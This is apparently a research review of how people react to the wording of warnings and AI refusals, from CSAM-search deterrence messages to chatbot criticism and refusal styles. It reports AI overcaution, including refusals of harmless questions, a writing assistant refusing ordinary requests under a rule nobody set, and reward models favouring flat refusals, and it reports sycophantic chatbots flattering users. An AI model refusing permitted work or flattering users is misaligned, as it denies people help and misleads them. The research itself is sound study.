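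In the 2024 trial, the deterrent warning with an image stopped more men than the therapeutic one with an image, but chance might produce a gap about as large as the 12 points observed. The Prichard team concluded both approaches were useful. Therapeutic wording cut attempts substantially, so a warning doesn't have to threaten people to deter them.

These results are weak evidence about moralizing. The warnings in the first two trials informed men about harm or threatened them with the law, but none told them to be ashamed. The men who saw a warning also had an extra screen to click through, and any interruption might have made some of them reconsider. The researchers recorded only one decision on one site, so a man who left could have stopped looking for pornography or gone to another site for it.

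### When the search is blocked

A newer experiment tested something closer to a refusal. Ahmia, a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, blocks searches that include known CSAM terms and shows a message with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) varied this message across more than 3 million blocked searches over 140 days. Some people saw a neutral message, and others saw messages with various themes and framings.

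The neutral message produced the fewest clicks on the help link, and a message focused on harm produced the most. The search was blocked whichever message appeared, so this resembles a test of the effect of tone. It is a serious counterexample to the idea that a refusal should always be as bland as possible. But a message can stress harm without condemning the reader. The result supports giving reasons, such as "These images hurt children," more than it supports insults, such as "You're disgusting."

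Across the site, the share of messages that led to a click rose from 8.73 percent before the campaign to 15.67 percent during it. According to *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a companion report from the Finnish charity Protect Children, the team changed the design of the messages as well as their wording, so the wording may not account for all of the rise. People clicked for help more than 380,000 times over the 140 days, but one person can click many times, and a click doesn't mean that someone started the programme.

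The charity also surveyed more than 6,000 people who had searched for CSAM. Of those who had seen a warning, 17 percent said they had clicked for help or information, and three quarters said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. People who answered the survey may be more open to change than those who ignored it, and the three-quarters figure could include people who felt uneasy but carried on.

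### The reThink chatbot

The reThink project tried to connect people whose searches were blocked to a helpline. From February 2021, people in the UK who searched Pornhub for terms linked to CSAM saw a warning that directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022, the project added a chatbot that gave prepared replies to the warning page. About 80 percent of the people who interacted with the chatbot used its buttons rather than typing.

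Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted what happened after about 2.8 million displays:

- 1,656 requests for information about Stop It Now and its services
- 490 visits to the Stop It Now website directly from the chatbot
- at least 68 calls or chats with the helpline, from 46 people

That is about one website visit for every 5,700 displays. The number of people is uncertain because one person could see the chatbot repeatedly. The total also leaves out visits that came directly from the warning, so it can't be compared with the click rate on Ahmia. Even so, offering help isn't enough to get most people to accept it.

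Searches for CSAM on Pornhub in the UK fell during a project that used a warning and a chatbot to deter them. NWG Network, a British network against child exploitation, reports that in 82 percent of sessions people stopped searching for CSAM after one warning. The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation* credits the warning and chatbot with reducing searches, but the foundation helped run the project. The evaluation also has no data from before the warnings began, so the decline may have had other causes. People may have stopped because the blocked search returned nothing, or they may have learned which words to avoid or moved to another site.

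Scanlan and colleagues examined a sample of 132 conversations with the chatbot and found that some people had disappointing experiences. They recommended a chatbot that responded better to what people typed and could transfer them to a human. Referrals from the chatbot to the website fell over time, while contacts with the helpline from all sources rose.

### What decides the direction

The user's purpose probably matters most, because it determines whether it is good for the message to make them leave. A warning that makes someone close a page of illegal images has worked, but a refusal that makes someone who has mixed pills and alcohol close the chat may have cut them off from advice they urgently need. This is an inference from separate studies, as none of these experiments gave the same message to people seeking help and people seeking to do harm.

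It can also be hard to tell a user's purpose from a single request. Someone asking about a lethal dose might be suicidal, worried about a friend or planning to hurt someone. A message can also fail with the people who most need it. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* found that messages against ISIS reduced support for the group, but not in their target audience. A stern tone that works on average could still get a bad result with the users most likely to harm themselves or others.

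There is better evidence that the effect of a disapproving message depends on whether people already feel ashamed. Agrawal and Duhachek randomly assigned participants to feel shame and found that a shaming advertisement then worked less well on them. Random assignment makes this a real test of whether shame changes the effect, although the participants were students and the advertisements were about drinking.

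Disapproving messages should be more likely to backfire when people have an easy alternative, since anyone annoyed can go elsewhere. This is also an inference, because the warning trials didn't follow people to other sites. A warning that police can trace an IP address applies to every site the person might visit next, whereas a chatbot's disapproval stops when the user closes the chat, so it gives them less reason to avoid a forum with worse information.

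Research has partly tested whether offering a next step helps. Studies of frightening health messages generally find that they persuade more when they also tell people something effective they can do. But every message in the Ahmia experiment, including the neutral one, had a help link, so the experiment tested the wording around the link rather than the link itself. The reThink team switched its chatbot off for four weeks in 2023 to measure its effect, but the team had also changed the warning's wording twice in the previous two months and couldn't separate the effects.

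## Does judgment from a machine affect people as judgment from a person does?

A patient who feels scolded by a doctor knows that the doctor now has an opinion of them, may share it with colleagues and will be at the next appointment. None of this is obviously true of a chatbot. The evidence about clinicians and campaigns applies to AI assistants only if people can feel judged by software.

In the most direct comparison so far, criticism attributed to an AI changed people's minds about as much as the same criticism attributed to a person. But people seem to worry less about being judged by an AI, and it is unclear how much disapproval from an AI can shame them.

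### Why some people choose a chatbot

Some people turn to a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 US adults who had used conversational AI during a mental health crisis. A third said they chose it because they feared judgment from the people they could have turned to, and 26 percent said they didn't want to burden anyone. One respondent, who was distressed about being LGBTQ+, hadn't come out to family or friends and described living in a homophobic area.

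For someone in that position, a lecture from the chatbot would remove the reason they came. It might even hurt more than a lecture from a relative, because they wouldn't be expecting it. This is a guess, since Ajmani and colleagues didn't ask about lectures.

If a lecture did make such people leave early, they could also miss help that the conversation might have led them to. After talking to the AI, 20 percent of respondents sought professional care, 18 percent talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22 percent used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested. One person said the chatbot had calmed them enough to call their regular therapist in the morning.

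No respondent reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One got frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. This is closer to an effect of being denied help than an effect of tone, since the account describes no criticism from the chatbot.

People may hold back from a chatbot too. Another respondent, asking about their own condition, wrote "how can I tell if a 41 year old woman has undiagnosed bipolar?" This may just be how people type into a search engine, but an assistant could not tell from the question that the woman was the user, or that she was in crisis.

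Ajmani and colleagues recruited respondents through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a US charity. Of these respondents, 79 percent were satisfied with the conversation they described, but people whom a chatbot had put off for good were probably less likely to take part. The researchers didn't collect transcripts, so they relied on what respondents remembered of the replies.

### Telling a machine and telling a person

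Experiments on this question predate modern chatbots. In 2014 Gale Lucas and her colleagues at the University of Southern California published a study of 239 adults who came to a lab for a mock clinic interview with a computer-generated "virtual human", according to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. USC Today reported that people were more honest about their symptoms, however embarrassing, when they believed that no human was observing. The researchers, quoted in Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, attributed this to a sense that "no one is observing or judging".

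That phrase contains two explanations, with different implications for a chatbot that moralizes. If people open up because nobody is watching, a reproach from software might not matter much, since there is still nobody watching. But if they open up because they expect no criticism, a reproach would make them less open.

*It's Only a Computer*, a conference paper by the same group (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues), favours the first explanation. Either a person or a program controlled the interviews, and the researchers independently varied whether participants believed a person or a program was in control. Those who believed it was a program reported less resistance to disclosing and less effort to make a good impression. Who was really in control affected only how usable people found the system. But the group was interested in interviewers designed to be supportive, and didn't test what happens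 when an interviewer criticizes.

Making a machine more humanlike may bring back some of the fear of judgment. Cox's short review of research on conversational software, *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), describes an experiment by Pickard and Roster in which people were more likely to disclose something shameful to a voice with no body than to an on-screen character or a human interviewer. People may also feel more judged by a chatbot that recalls exactly what they said. Moral criticism is humanlike, so a lecture might make a chatbot feel more like a person. However, Cox doesn't discuss lectures and notes that studies of humanlike features have had conflicting results.

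Users also disagree about whether it is safe to confide in a machine. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), one participant felt comfortable because the chatbot "wasn't a real person", while another was uneasy because it was a bot that could pass on their information.

Two experiments from 2026 cast doubt on the idea that people generally prefer to confide in machines. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with them being asked whether they ever saw or heard things others didn't. People were most willing to disclose private information to a doctor in person (an average rating of 4.78), less willing with a doctor through a computer (4.23) and least willing with a chatbot (3.85).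 They also didn't feel significantly less inhibited with the chatbot.

The gap between the chatbot and the doctor on a computer could be due to chance. It is also a poor test of humans against machines, because many people in the doctor group seem to have thought they were chatting with a machine. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether they had, the doctor group averaged 5.12 and the chatbot group 5.92. The evidence is stronger that people would rather discuss such symptoms face to face than in a text chat.

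The other experiment, *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), used a much better sample of 1,388 adults from a Dutch panel based on random samples of households. Each participant imagined using a chatbot for two health conditions, one more sensitive to discuss than the other. Their willingness to share personal information averaged 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5 and did not differ significantly with the sensitivity of the topic. They were slightly less inclined to use a chatbot for the sensitive topics (2.75 against 2.83).

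If people valued chatbots mainly for sparing them judgment, participants should have been keener on them for sensitive topics. But the scenarios began after a visit to a doctor or psychologist, so the imagined patient had already faced the person who might judge them. Only 57 percent of participants said they had ever used an AI chatbot, and the experiment didn't include a human listener for comparison.

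These averages are compatible with the crisis survey. Most people may have no particular wish to confide in a machine, while a minority choose one because they fear other people. A moralizing refusal would then mostly harm that minority, and a study of average users could miss the harm.

### How much a chatbot's moral opinion counts

Disapproval from other people is unpleasant partly because they can act on it by gossiping or keeping their distance. A chatbot can't shun anyone in the ordinary way, so users may not care about its disapproval.

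*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic experiment on group pressure to compare the influence of people and AI. Participants at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some first heard answers from other people on a video call, including six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. Others heard a supposed AI give a verdict, either alone or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On most of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what people would normally choose.

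The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, and the AI that gave only verdicts influenced them much less. The conformity scores, where lower means more conformity, were 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without.

The participants also entered an answer on a private form. In the human group, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the private ones, so people often went along with the group while privately disagreeing. With the AIs, fewer than 3 percent differed. One participant explained why the AI didn't worry them: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

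People hid their real opinions from a disapproving group, but almost never from a machine that expressed disapproval. If the same holds for drug use or suicidal thoughts, disapproval from a chatbot should lead people to hide much less than disapproval from a doctor would.

That is very uncertain. The study compared one AI with six people, and a single human might have exerted less pressure than a group. The AI also gave its opinion only on imaginary dilemmas, not on anything the participants had done. Participants' moods worsened about as much in every group, including one that heard no opinions, so even the six people's opinions caused no detectable extra distress.

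Other researchers dispute that a chatbot needs to give reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice influenced people's judgments either way, and the paper cites earlier experiments in which moral advice from AI was about as influential as advice from humans. The effects may also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Their judgments became stricter or more lenient, depending on the chatbot's instructions, and the shift was larger two weeks later.

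The participants in that experiment didn't realize the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A user who reads "It's reckless and wrong" will almost certainly notice the attempt, and may resist because of it.

Trust in a chatbot that passes moral judgment also depends on the stakes. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Participants talked about stress with either a warm or a formal chatbot, which then gave its view of a moral dilemma. Warmth alone made little difference to whether people saw the chatbot as capable of moral choice or concern. When no lives were at risk, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more, but when lives were at risk, they credited the formal one with more moral capacity, especially if it weighed the consequences.

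A question about mixing pills and alcohol is closer to the second situation. If the finding carries over, a serious explanation of the danger might earn more respect than effusive sympathy. But Zhang and Zhao's chatbot judged a dilemma, and people may react differently when a chatbot judges them.

These experiments suggest that people can take a chatbot's moral arguments seriously without fearing its disapproval. A reproach could still shame someone with a lot of self-stigma, even if they think the chatbot's opinion is worthless. None of these experiments selected people who were ashamed of something.

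### When a chatbot is blunt

The closest evidence on how chatbot criticism feels comes from an experiment on lifestyle advice. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people in the US to play someone who was about to ignore good advice, for example by ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to talk them out of it in one of three styles:

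- The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not buy a new larger television."
- The polite one made suggestions, sometimes after saying that it respected the user's choice.
- The disfluent one let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, as in "you're opting for a um, perhaps not the most health-conscious choice."

Participants then rated statements about the message from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

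| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Disfluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made me angry | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threatened my freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Made me feel guilty or ashamed | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Was persuasive | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot made people less angry than either of the others did, and they saw it as less of a threat to their freedom. These differences were medium to large by the usual standards. So software can provoke reactance too, and its wording affects how much.

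The reactions were mild, though. Every average in the table is below 4, the middle of the scale, so people on the whole disagreed that even the direct chatbot had angered them. But they were playing a part, and someone who really wanted the fast food or the pills might have minded more.

The guilt ratings are the most relevant to shame. Blunt orders annoyed people but didn't make them feel significantly guiltier than polite suggestions did. The disfluent chatbot did make people feel guiltier than the polite one, perhaps because its slips seemed to reveal a real opinion, but the difference was fairly small. Each person rated two conversations, and the analysis seems to have treated all 316 ratings as independent, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. The differences in anger and threat are large enough to remain convincing despite this problem.

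None of the three chatbots refused anything, and none moralized in the full sense, since even the direct one gave orders without calling anybody irresponsible. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether the same words would have stung more from a person.

Research on robots is mixed on whether a humanlike adviser provokes more resistance. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Ghazali and colleagues on dietary advice, in which commands caused more reactance as plain text than from a robot with body language. Roubroeks and colleagues found the reverse in a study of sustainability advice, where a more humanlike adviser caused more reactance, especially when its language was controlling. Cox and colleagues also cite a study in which people exercised harder with an impolite robot coach than with a polite one, which some found disingenuous.

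### When a chatbot disagrees

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter users too much, shows that developers could do harm by removing all criticism from an AI's responses, even if people dislike being criticized by an AI.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being the person in a quarrel who most readers of an online forum had thought was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds of chat with an AI that either took their side or disagreed with them.

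Afterwards, participants rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing, and how likely they were to use the same adviser again. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were, on a seven-point scale, when the adviser took the participant's side.

| Experiment | Participants | Willingness to repair | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|
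| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair was about 28, 21 and 10 percent lower with the adviser that took the user's side. Likelihood of using that adviser again was 13 percent higher in the first and third experiments. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75 percent of those whose adviser had disagreed with them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whose adviser had told them they were right.

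So an AI that disagrees can help people see their own part in a quarrel, but they may like it less. A developer who judged replies only by whether users came back would favour the flattering AI. The disagreeing AI may have helped partly because it was more likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The second experiment is the most direct test of whether criticism from a machine affects people as criticism from a person does. Cheng and colleagues gave people identical replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The label made no detectable difference to how right people thought they were or to their willingness to make amends. But people trusted the adviser more, especially its integrity, when told it was human, and were more likely to want its advice again. People can apparently accept criticism from an AI while thinking less of the source. The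 experiment did not measure whether the criticism made them feel ashamed.

The disagreeing AI's written replies in the first two experiments were fairly courteous, but the live version had harsher instructions. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Even so, people who talked to it were more willing to make amends than those who talked to the flattering AI.

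This is some evidence that moral criticism from a chatbot can do good, but the study had no neutral comparison. Flattery making people more stubborn could explain part or all of the gap, in which case the criticism itself might have achieved little. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral AI partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. That supports voicing disapproval when a user is planning to hurt someone, although a refusal is harder to mistake for approval than neutral advice is.

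The experiments don't test moralizing refusals, because the AI never refused. People came to discuss whether they were right in a quarrel, so they were at least partly asking for its moral opinion, which someone asking about a dose is not. The two AIs also reached opposite verdicts, so they differed in more than tone. The first experiment varied style separately, and a warm, chatty tone didn't change people's willingness to repair the relationship compared with a neutral one. However, neither version was designed to be harsh.

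Criticism is also easier to accept over a low-stakes quarrel than over a drug problem or a suicidal crisis, and the researchers chose such quarrels to avoid upsetting participants. They asked participants whether they would use the AI again, but didn't track whether they did or whom they asked instead.

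## How do people react to the wording of AI refusals?

People dislike being refused by an AI, but they mind less if the refusal comes with a reason, an alternative or some general information. It is much less clear whether moralizing makes a refusal worse. Li and colleagues found that models often describe a request as wrong when they refuse it, but few studies of users' reactions have included refusals that scold the user. Most of these studies also varied how much help the user received, so the effect of wording is hard to isolate. Some people in distress say that refusals made them feel ashamed, but neutral wording could have that effect too.

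### Five replies to harmless-looking questions

Zheng and colleagues tested five kinds of reply in an experiment where 480 participants each put eight questions to simulated chatbots, giving 3,840 sets of ratings. Participants had to imagine a motive for each question. For example, they might imagine asking for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone who wanted to adapt the jokes to offend people.

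GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, calculated from the paper's regression results. A redirection declines the request but offers information on a safer topic.

| Reply | Satisfied | Frustrated | Hurt, bothered or distressed | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 1.88 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 2.14 | 4.28 |
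| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.08 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.46 | 2.51 |

Partial compliance did far better than any of the open refusals. But when participants rated how fully the chatbot had done what they asked, partial compliance scored only 1.34 points below a full answer, while a flat refusal scored 4.18 points below. Participants evidently saw the vague reply as most of an answer, so its advantage comes at least partly from its content.

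The flat refusal and the refusal with a reason are closer in content, since neither gave people what they wanted. The instructions for GPT-4o included the sample reason that the information could enable harmful activities. Participants felt about 0.4 points less hurt or bothered by a refusal with a reason than by a flat one. This is some evidence that an ethics-based refusal need not feel more judgmental than a flat one. But a reason also gives people information, and Zheng and colleagues didn't design any of the replies to criticize the user.

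The experiment is also a poor test of shame because the questions were innocent. One was "How do vaccines work?" and another asked about the benefits of a balanced diet. It is annoying when a chatbot refuses to answer questions like these, but people have no reason to be ashamed of asking them.

On average, the imagined motive made almost no difference to satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues report that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals, but their figures seem to show the opposite. Their model has a separate penalty for replies that didn't suit the motive, such as refusing someone with a harmless motive. With that penalty included, people with a harmless motive were about 0.7 points less satisfied with a flat refusal than people with a harmful one, perhaps because they had more reason to feel misjudged. The two groups were about equally satisfied with partial compliance.

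Participants preferred full answers even when imagining a harmful motive. Their ratings may help a developer choose between refusals, but they don't show when an assistant should refuse.

Training may push assistants away from partial compliance, the kind of refusal that people mind least. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, which developers use to score replies during training, and also used GPT-4o as a judge. These scorers often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked flat refusal first when the user's motive was harmful.

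### Votes in Chatbot Arena

People who ask their own questions may react differently from people playing a part. On Chatbot Arena, users see two AI models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used a text classifier to sort the replies from 49,938 of these comparisons. A technical refusal cites a limit on what the model knows or can do, such as having no access to live data.

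| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethics-based refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch then adjusted for other differences, including which models were competing and the length of their replies. An ethics-based refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical one. Pasch suggests that users may take an ethics-based refusal as a judgment of their intentions and find it paternalistic.

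That may be true, but the votes don't show it, because Pasch's category of ethics-based refusals includes bare ones that don't moralize or even mention ethics. In the paper's example, someone asks how to hack a computer and the model replies, "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request."

The two kinds of refusal also responded to different requests. A user may accept that a model can't look up the current gold price, but when it won't write an edgy joke, the user can see that it could have, and the rival model may have written one. This could make an ethics-based refusal more irritating even if it is politely worded.

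The answers with caveats are better evidence of the effect of moral comment. In one of Pasch's examples, a user asked for a betting formula to recover losses, and the model wrote that it didn't encourage gambling before supplying some formulas. After the same adjustments, an ethical caveat lowered an answer's chance of winning by 7 points, and a technical caveat lowered it by 10.

Voters seem to have minded mostly not getting an answer, rather than moral comment, since the ethical caveat did not lose more votes than the technical one. But a caveat is milder than a reproach, and people may forgive an unwanted comment that comes with what they asked for.

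Voters were a little more tolerant when the request was clearly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30 percent of the prompts that drew an ethics-based refusal. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for refusals of unflagged ones. The unflagged prompts included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

Longer ethics-based refusals also did better, with an increase of one standard deviation in length associated with a 9-point higher chance of winning. Long refusals have more room for explanations and alternatives, but also for lectures, so this result doesn't show that users welcome any particular addition.

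Chatbot Arena probably overstates how much people dislike refusals, because voters can often see the answer that the refusing model didn't give. Users of an ordinary chatbot would have to look for that answer elsewhere.

### Refusals that include an opinion

An earlier experiment included a style closer to moralizing. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of denying a request: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, an "opinionated" one, and a "diverting" one that steers the user towards something else. One study tested requests beyond the model's abilities, and another tested requests that its policies restricted.

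People reacted worst to the brief denial, which they found more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They apparently preferred even an opinion to no reason. They generally liked the diverting style, but the styles differed in content as well as tone, since suggesting something else to do is a form of help.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) adapted the factual, opinionated and diverting styles and made tone a separate feature. They asked 22 creative writers to react to refusals in five tones: standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational and criticizing. The writers had made ordinary requests, such as for story outlines connecting two paragraphs.

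Even refusals in the standard tone could moralize. In one, the chatbot told a writer that it was "inappropriate to ask AI" for full story outlines because it "diminishes the creative process". No safety rule required that refusal. Qin and colleagues wanted to see whether an unexpected refusal could make writers think about how much they relied on AI.

No style of refusal suited every writer. Their reactions depended on the stage of their work, their beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. In a preliminary study with eight writers, one said a refusal would be more acceptable with "a reasonable reason" and gentler if the AI first asked why they wanted help.

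This study is unusual because it deliberately included a critical tone, but interviews with 22 people can't measure how much difference the tone made. A writer told to do their own plotting also has less at stake than someone who has mixed pills and alcohol. Cox and colleagues' experiment with blunt and polite chatbots is a better controlled test of tone, but it didn't involve refusals.

### Refusals that judge nobody

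People can be very dissatisfied with a refusal that contains no judgment. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people the replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. Some replies were true and some were false. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals.

The wording was as neutral as possible: "I'm unable to answer that question." Two groups also got a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. These refusals were about uncertainty, so the person had done nothing to disapprove of.

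Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The reported differences imply averages of about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false answers and 1.4 for refusals.

People preferred the false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones. The false answers still scored about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy. Many people must therefore have thought them at least partly right, so the preference doesn't mean that people wanted answers they knew to be wrong. This is worrying when someone asks about drug doses, because they could find a confident but mistaken source more satisfying than a cautious one.

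Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals among the 18 replies, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for a system that often fails to answer.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of the harm a reproach might do. An unexplained neutral refusal scored about 1.2, close to the lowest possible score of 1. Adding "and you should be ashamed of asking" could hardly lower that score, however much the remark hurt. Researchers studying tone would need to ask people directly whether they felt judged or ashamed.

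Participants' overall ratings of the AI, which covered trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again, were similar whether it refused none, two or four of the questions. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the AI that never refused. But nobody in the experiment needed the answers, and people may be less forgiving when a refusal leaves them with a real problem.

### Refusals in times of distress

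People who use AI for emotional support may have much more at stake. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States in August 2025. Each person read accounts of refusals and rated their psychological effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

The average ratings were close to the midpoint of 4. Users gave 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Together, they rated effects within the first few hours at 3.49 and effects over days or longer at 4.07.

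The users' ratings varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 1.92 on a seven-point scale, so some people must have thought the refusals clearly harmful and others clearly helpful. The accounts came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences, so they may have made refusals look worse than usual. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused themselves when seeking this kind of support.

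Tang and colleagues then interviewed six users and ten professionals. One user, a woman with a disability, said she "felt shame" when the AI told her "I can't talk about that" or that she was bringing up something inappropriate. She experienced both responses as blame, although "I can't talk about that" is a neutral refusal.

If other people hear blame in neutral wording, removing moralizing language will help them less than one might hope, because they could still feel rejected. One professional thought that someone who was already hopeless or depressed would probably take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

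A refusal can also make people warier of sharing information. One man told an AI that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. The reply didn't criticize him, but he said such pushback made the AI seem no longer on his side, so he was unsure how the information might be used. He had originally found it easier to be honest with an AI because he didn't have to worry about what anyone would think.

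The woman who felt shame preferred plain refusals to disguised ones because she at least knew that something she had written had triggered the refusal. She had learned to recognize stock phrases in replies that seemed to continue the conversation but quietly changed the subject. She called this language "camouflaged" and said that it polluted the voice that was supposed to support her.

Her view conflicts with the results from Zheng and colleagues, whose participants much preferred a vague reply to an open refusal. But those participants saw each kind of refusal once. Someone who talks to the same chatbot for months has more chances to notice an evasion, and may then doubt its other replies. She also thought disguised refusals could feel gentler to people new to chatbots.

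Another user felt angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him, and compared it to losing a friend. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", and he wished he had listened sooner. A survey taken that day would have recorded his unhappiness but missed the benefit.

These interviews show that refusals can make people feel judged, but not how often. The participants volunteered, so the study may have attracted people with unusually strong experiences. They were also recalling whole conversations, and the change from a warm, attentive voice to an impersonal one may have hurt more than any particular phrase.

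### When a refusal ends in a referral

Many refusals to people in distress end with advice to contact a professional or a crisis line. Several of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed found such advice dismissive. The man who had mentioned his tiredness said being told to see a doctor was "infantilizing", since he obviously knew doctors existed. A referral can therefore seem condescending even without moral criticism.

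Other complaints were about what would happen if people followed the advice. The woman with a disability worried that calling 988, the US suicide and crisis line, could bring the police to her door for a welfare check. She also objected to suggestions that didn't account for her disability, such as taking a walk outside.

The man who later agreed with ChatGPT's advice lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, and he thought this made him lucky. The same referral might be useless to someone without care nearby, however kindly the AI worded it.

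The professionals were more supportive of referrals. One argued that nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret an AI's reply, so deferring to a human is safest. But another recognized that giving only a crisis number could make people feel the AI was "hanging up on them".

The law also affects how developers handle these conversations. According to Tang and colleagues, California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law signed in October 2025, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and requires reporting on how operators use these procedures. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules could encourage standard replies that protect the company but don't suit the person.

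A required referral can still be tailored to the person. One professional suggested asking whether the person would be more likely to use 988 or Crisis Text Line, which works by text message. She compared this to harm reduction, where a worker tries to engage the person in making a choice. Others wanted the AI to find local services. That could make a referral more useful, but it might require a location that some users would be reluctant to share.

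### What wording people ask for

The users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted refusals that put the limit in the system and didn't suggest that they had done something wrong. They and the professionals made several proposals:

- **Admit a limitation.** One user liked a message from Replika, a companion app: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic."
- **Give a protective reason.** Another suggested that the AI explain that it can make mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt the user.
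- **Check the meaning first.** The AI could say what it thinks the user means and ask "Am I right?" before it refuses.
- **Acknowledge feelings.** A professional suggested telling someone who wanted a romantic relationship with an AI that its refusal must be hard for them.
- **Keep listening.** The AI could let the user go on writing while explaining that it won't respond in the usual way.

The Replika message fits Pasch's finding that users penalize technical refusals less than ethics-based ones. But the message would be misleading if the model could discuss the topic and its developer had decided it shouldn't. Users who found out might trust later refusals even less. "I'm not able to discuss this here" also avoids blaming the user, without giving a false reason.

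Asking users what they mean before answering could prevent some refusals. Another user had asked ChatGPT about ritual uses of a prayer and was insulted when it replied that it couldn't break curses for her. Asking what she meant might have cleared this up. A professional described how clinicians ask about suicidal thoughts step by step, including whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out and has made previous attempts, and respond according to the risk.

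But clarifying questions have drawbacks. Answering them means disclosing more, possibly to a system that people already suspect of watching them, and someone with harmful intentions can lie. In an emergency the questions could also waste time, so the safety warning and the number to call should come first.

People also wanted to know the AI's limits in advance. The woman who had felt shame suggested that the AI briefly explain at the start what it can and can't do. A professional compared this to telling new patients when she would have to break confidentiality to keep them safe. Such a warning might make a later refusal feel less personal, but it could also discourage people from raising a subject at all.

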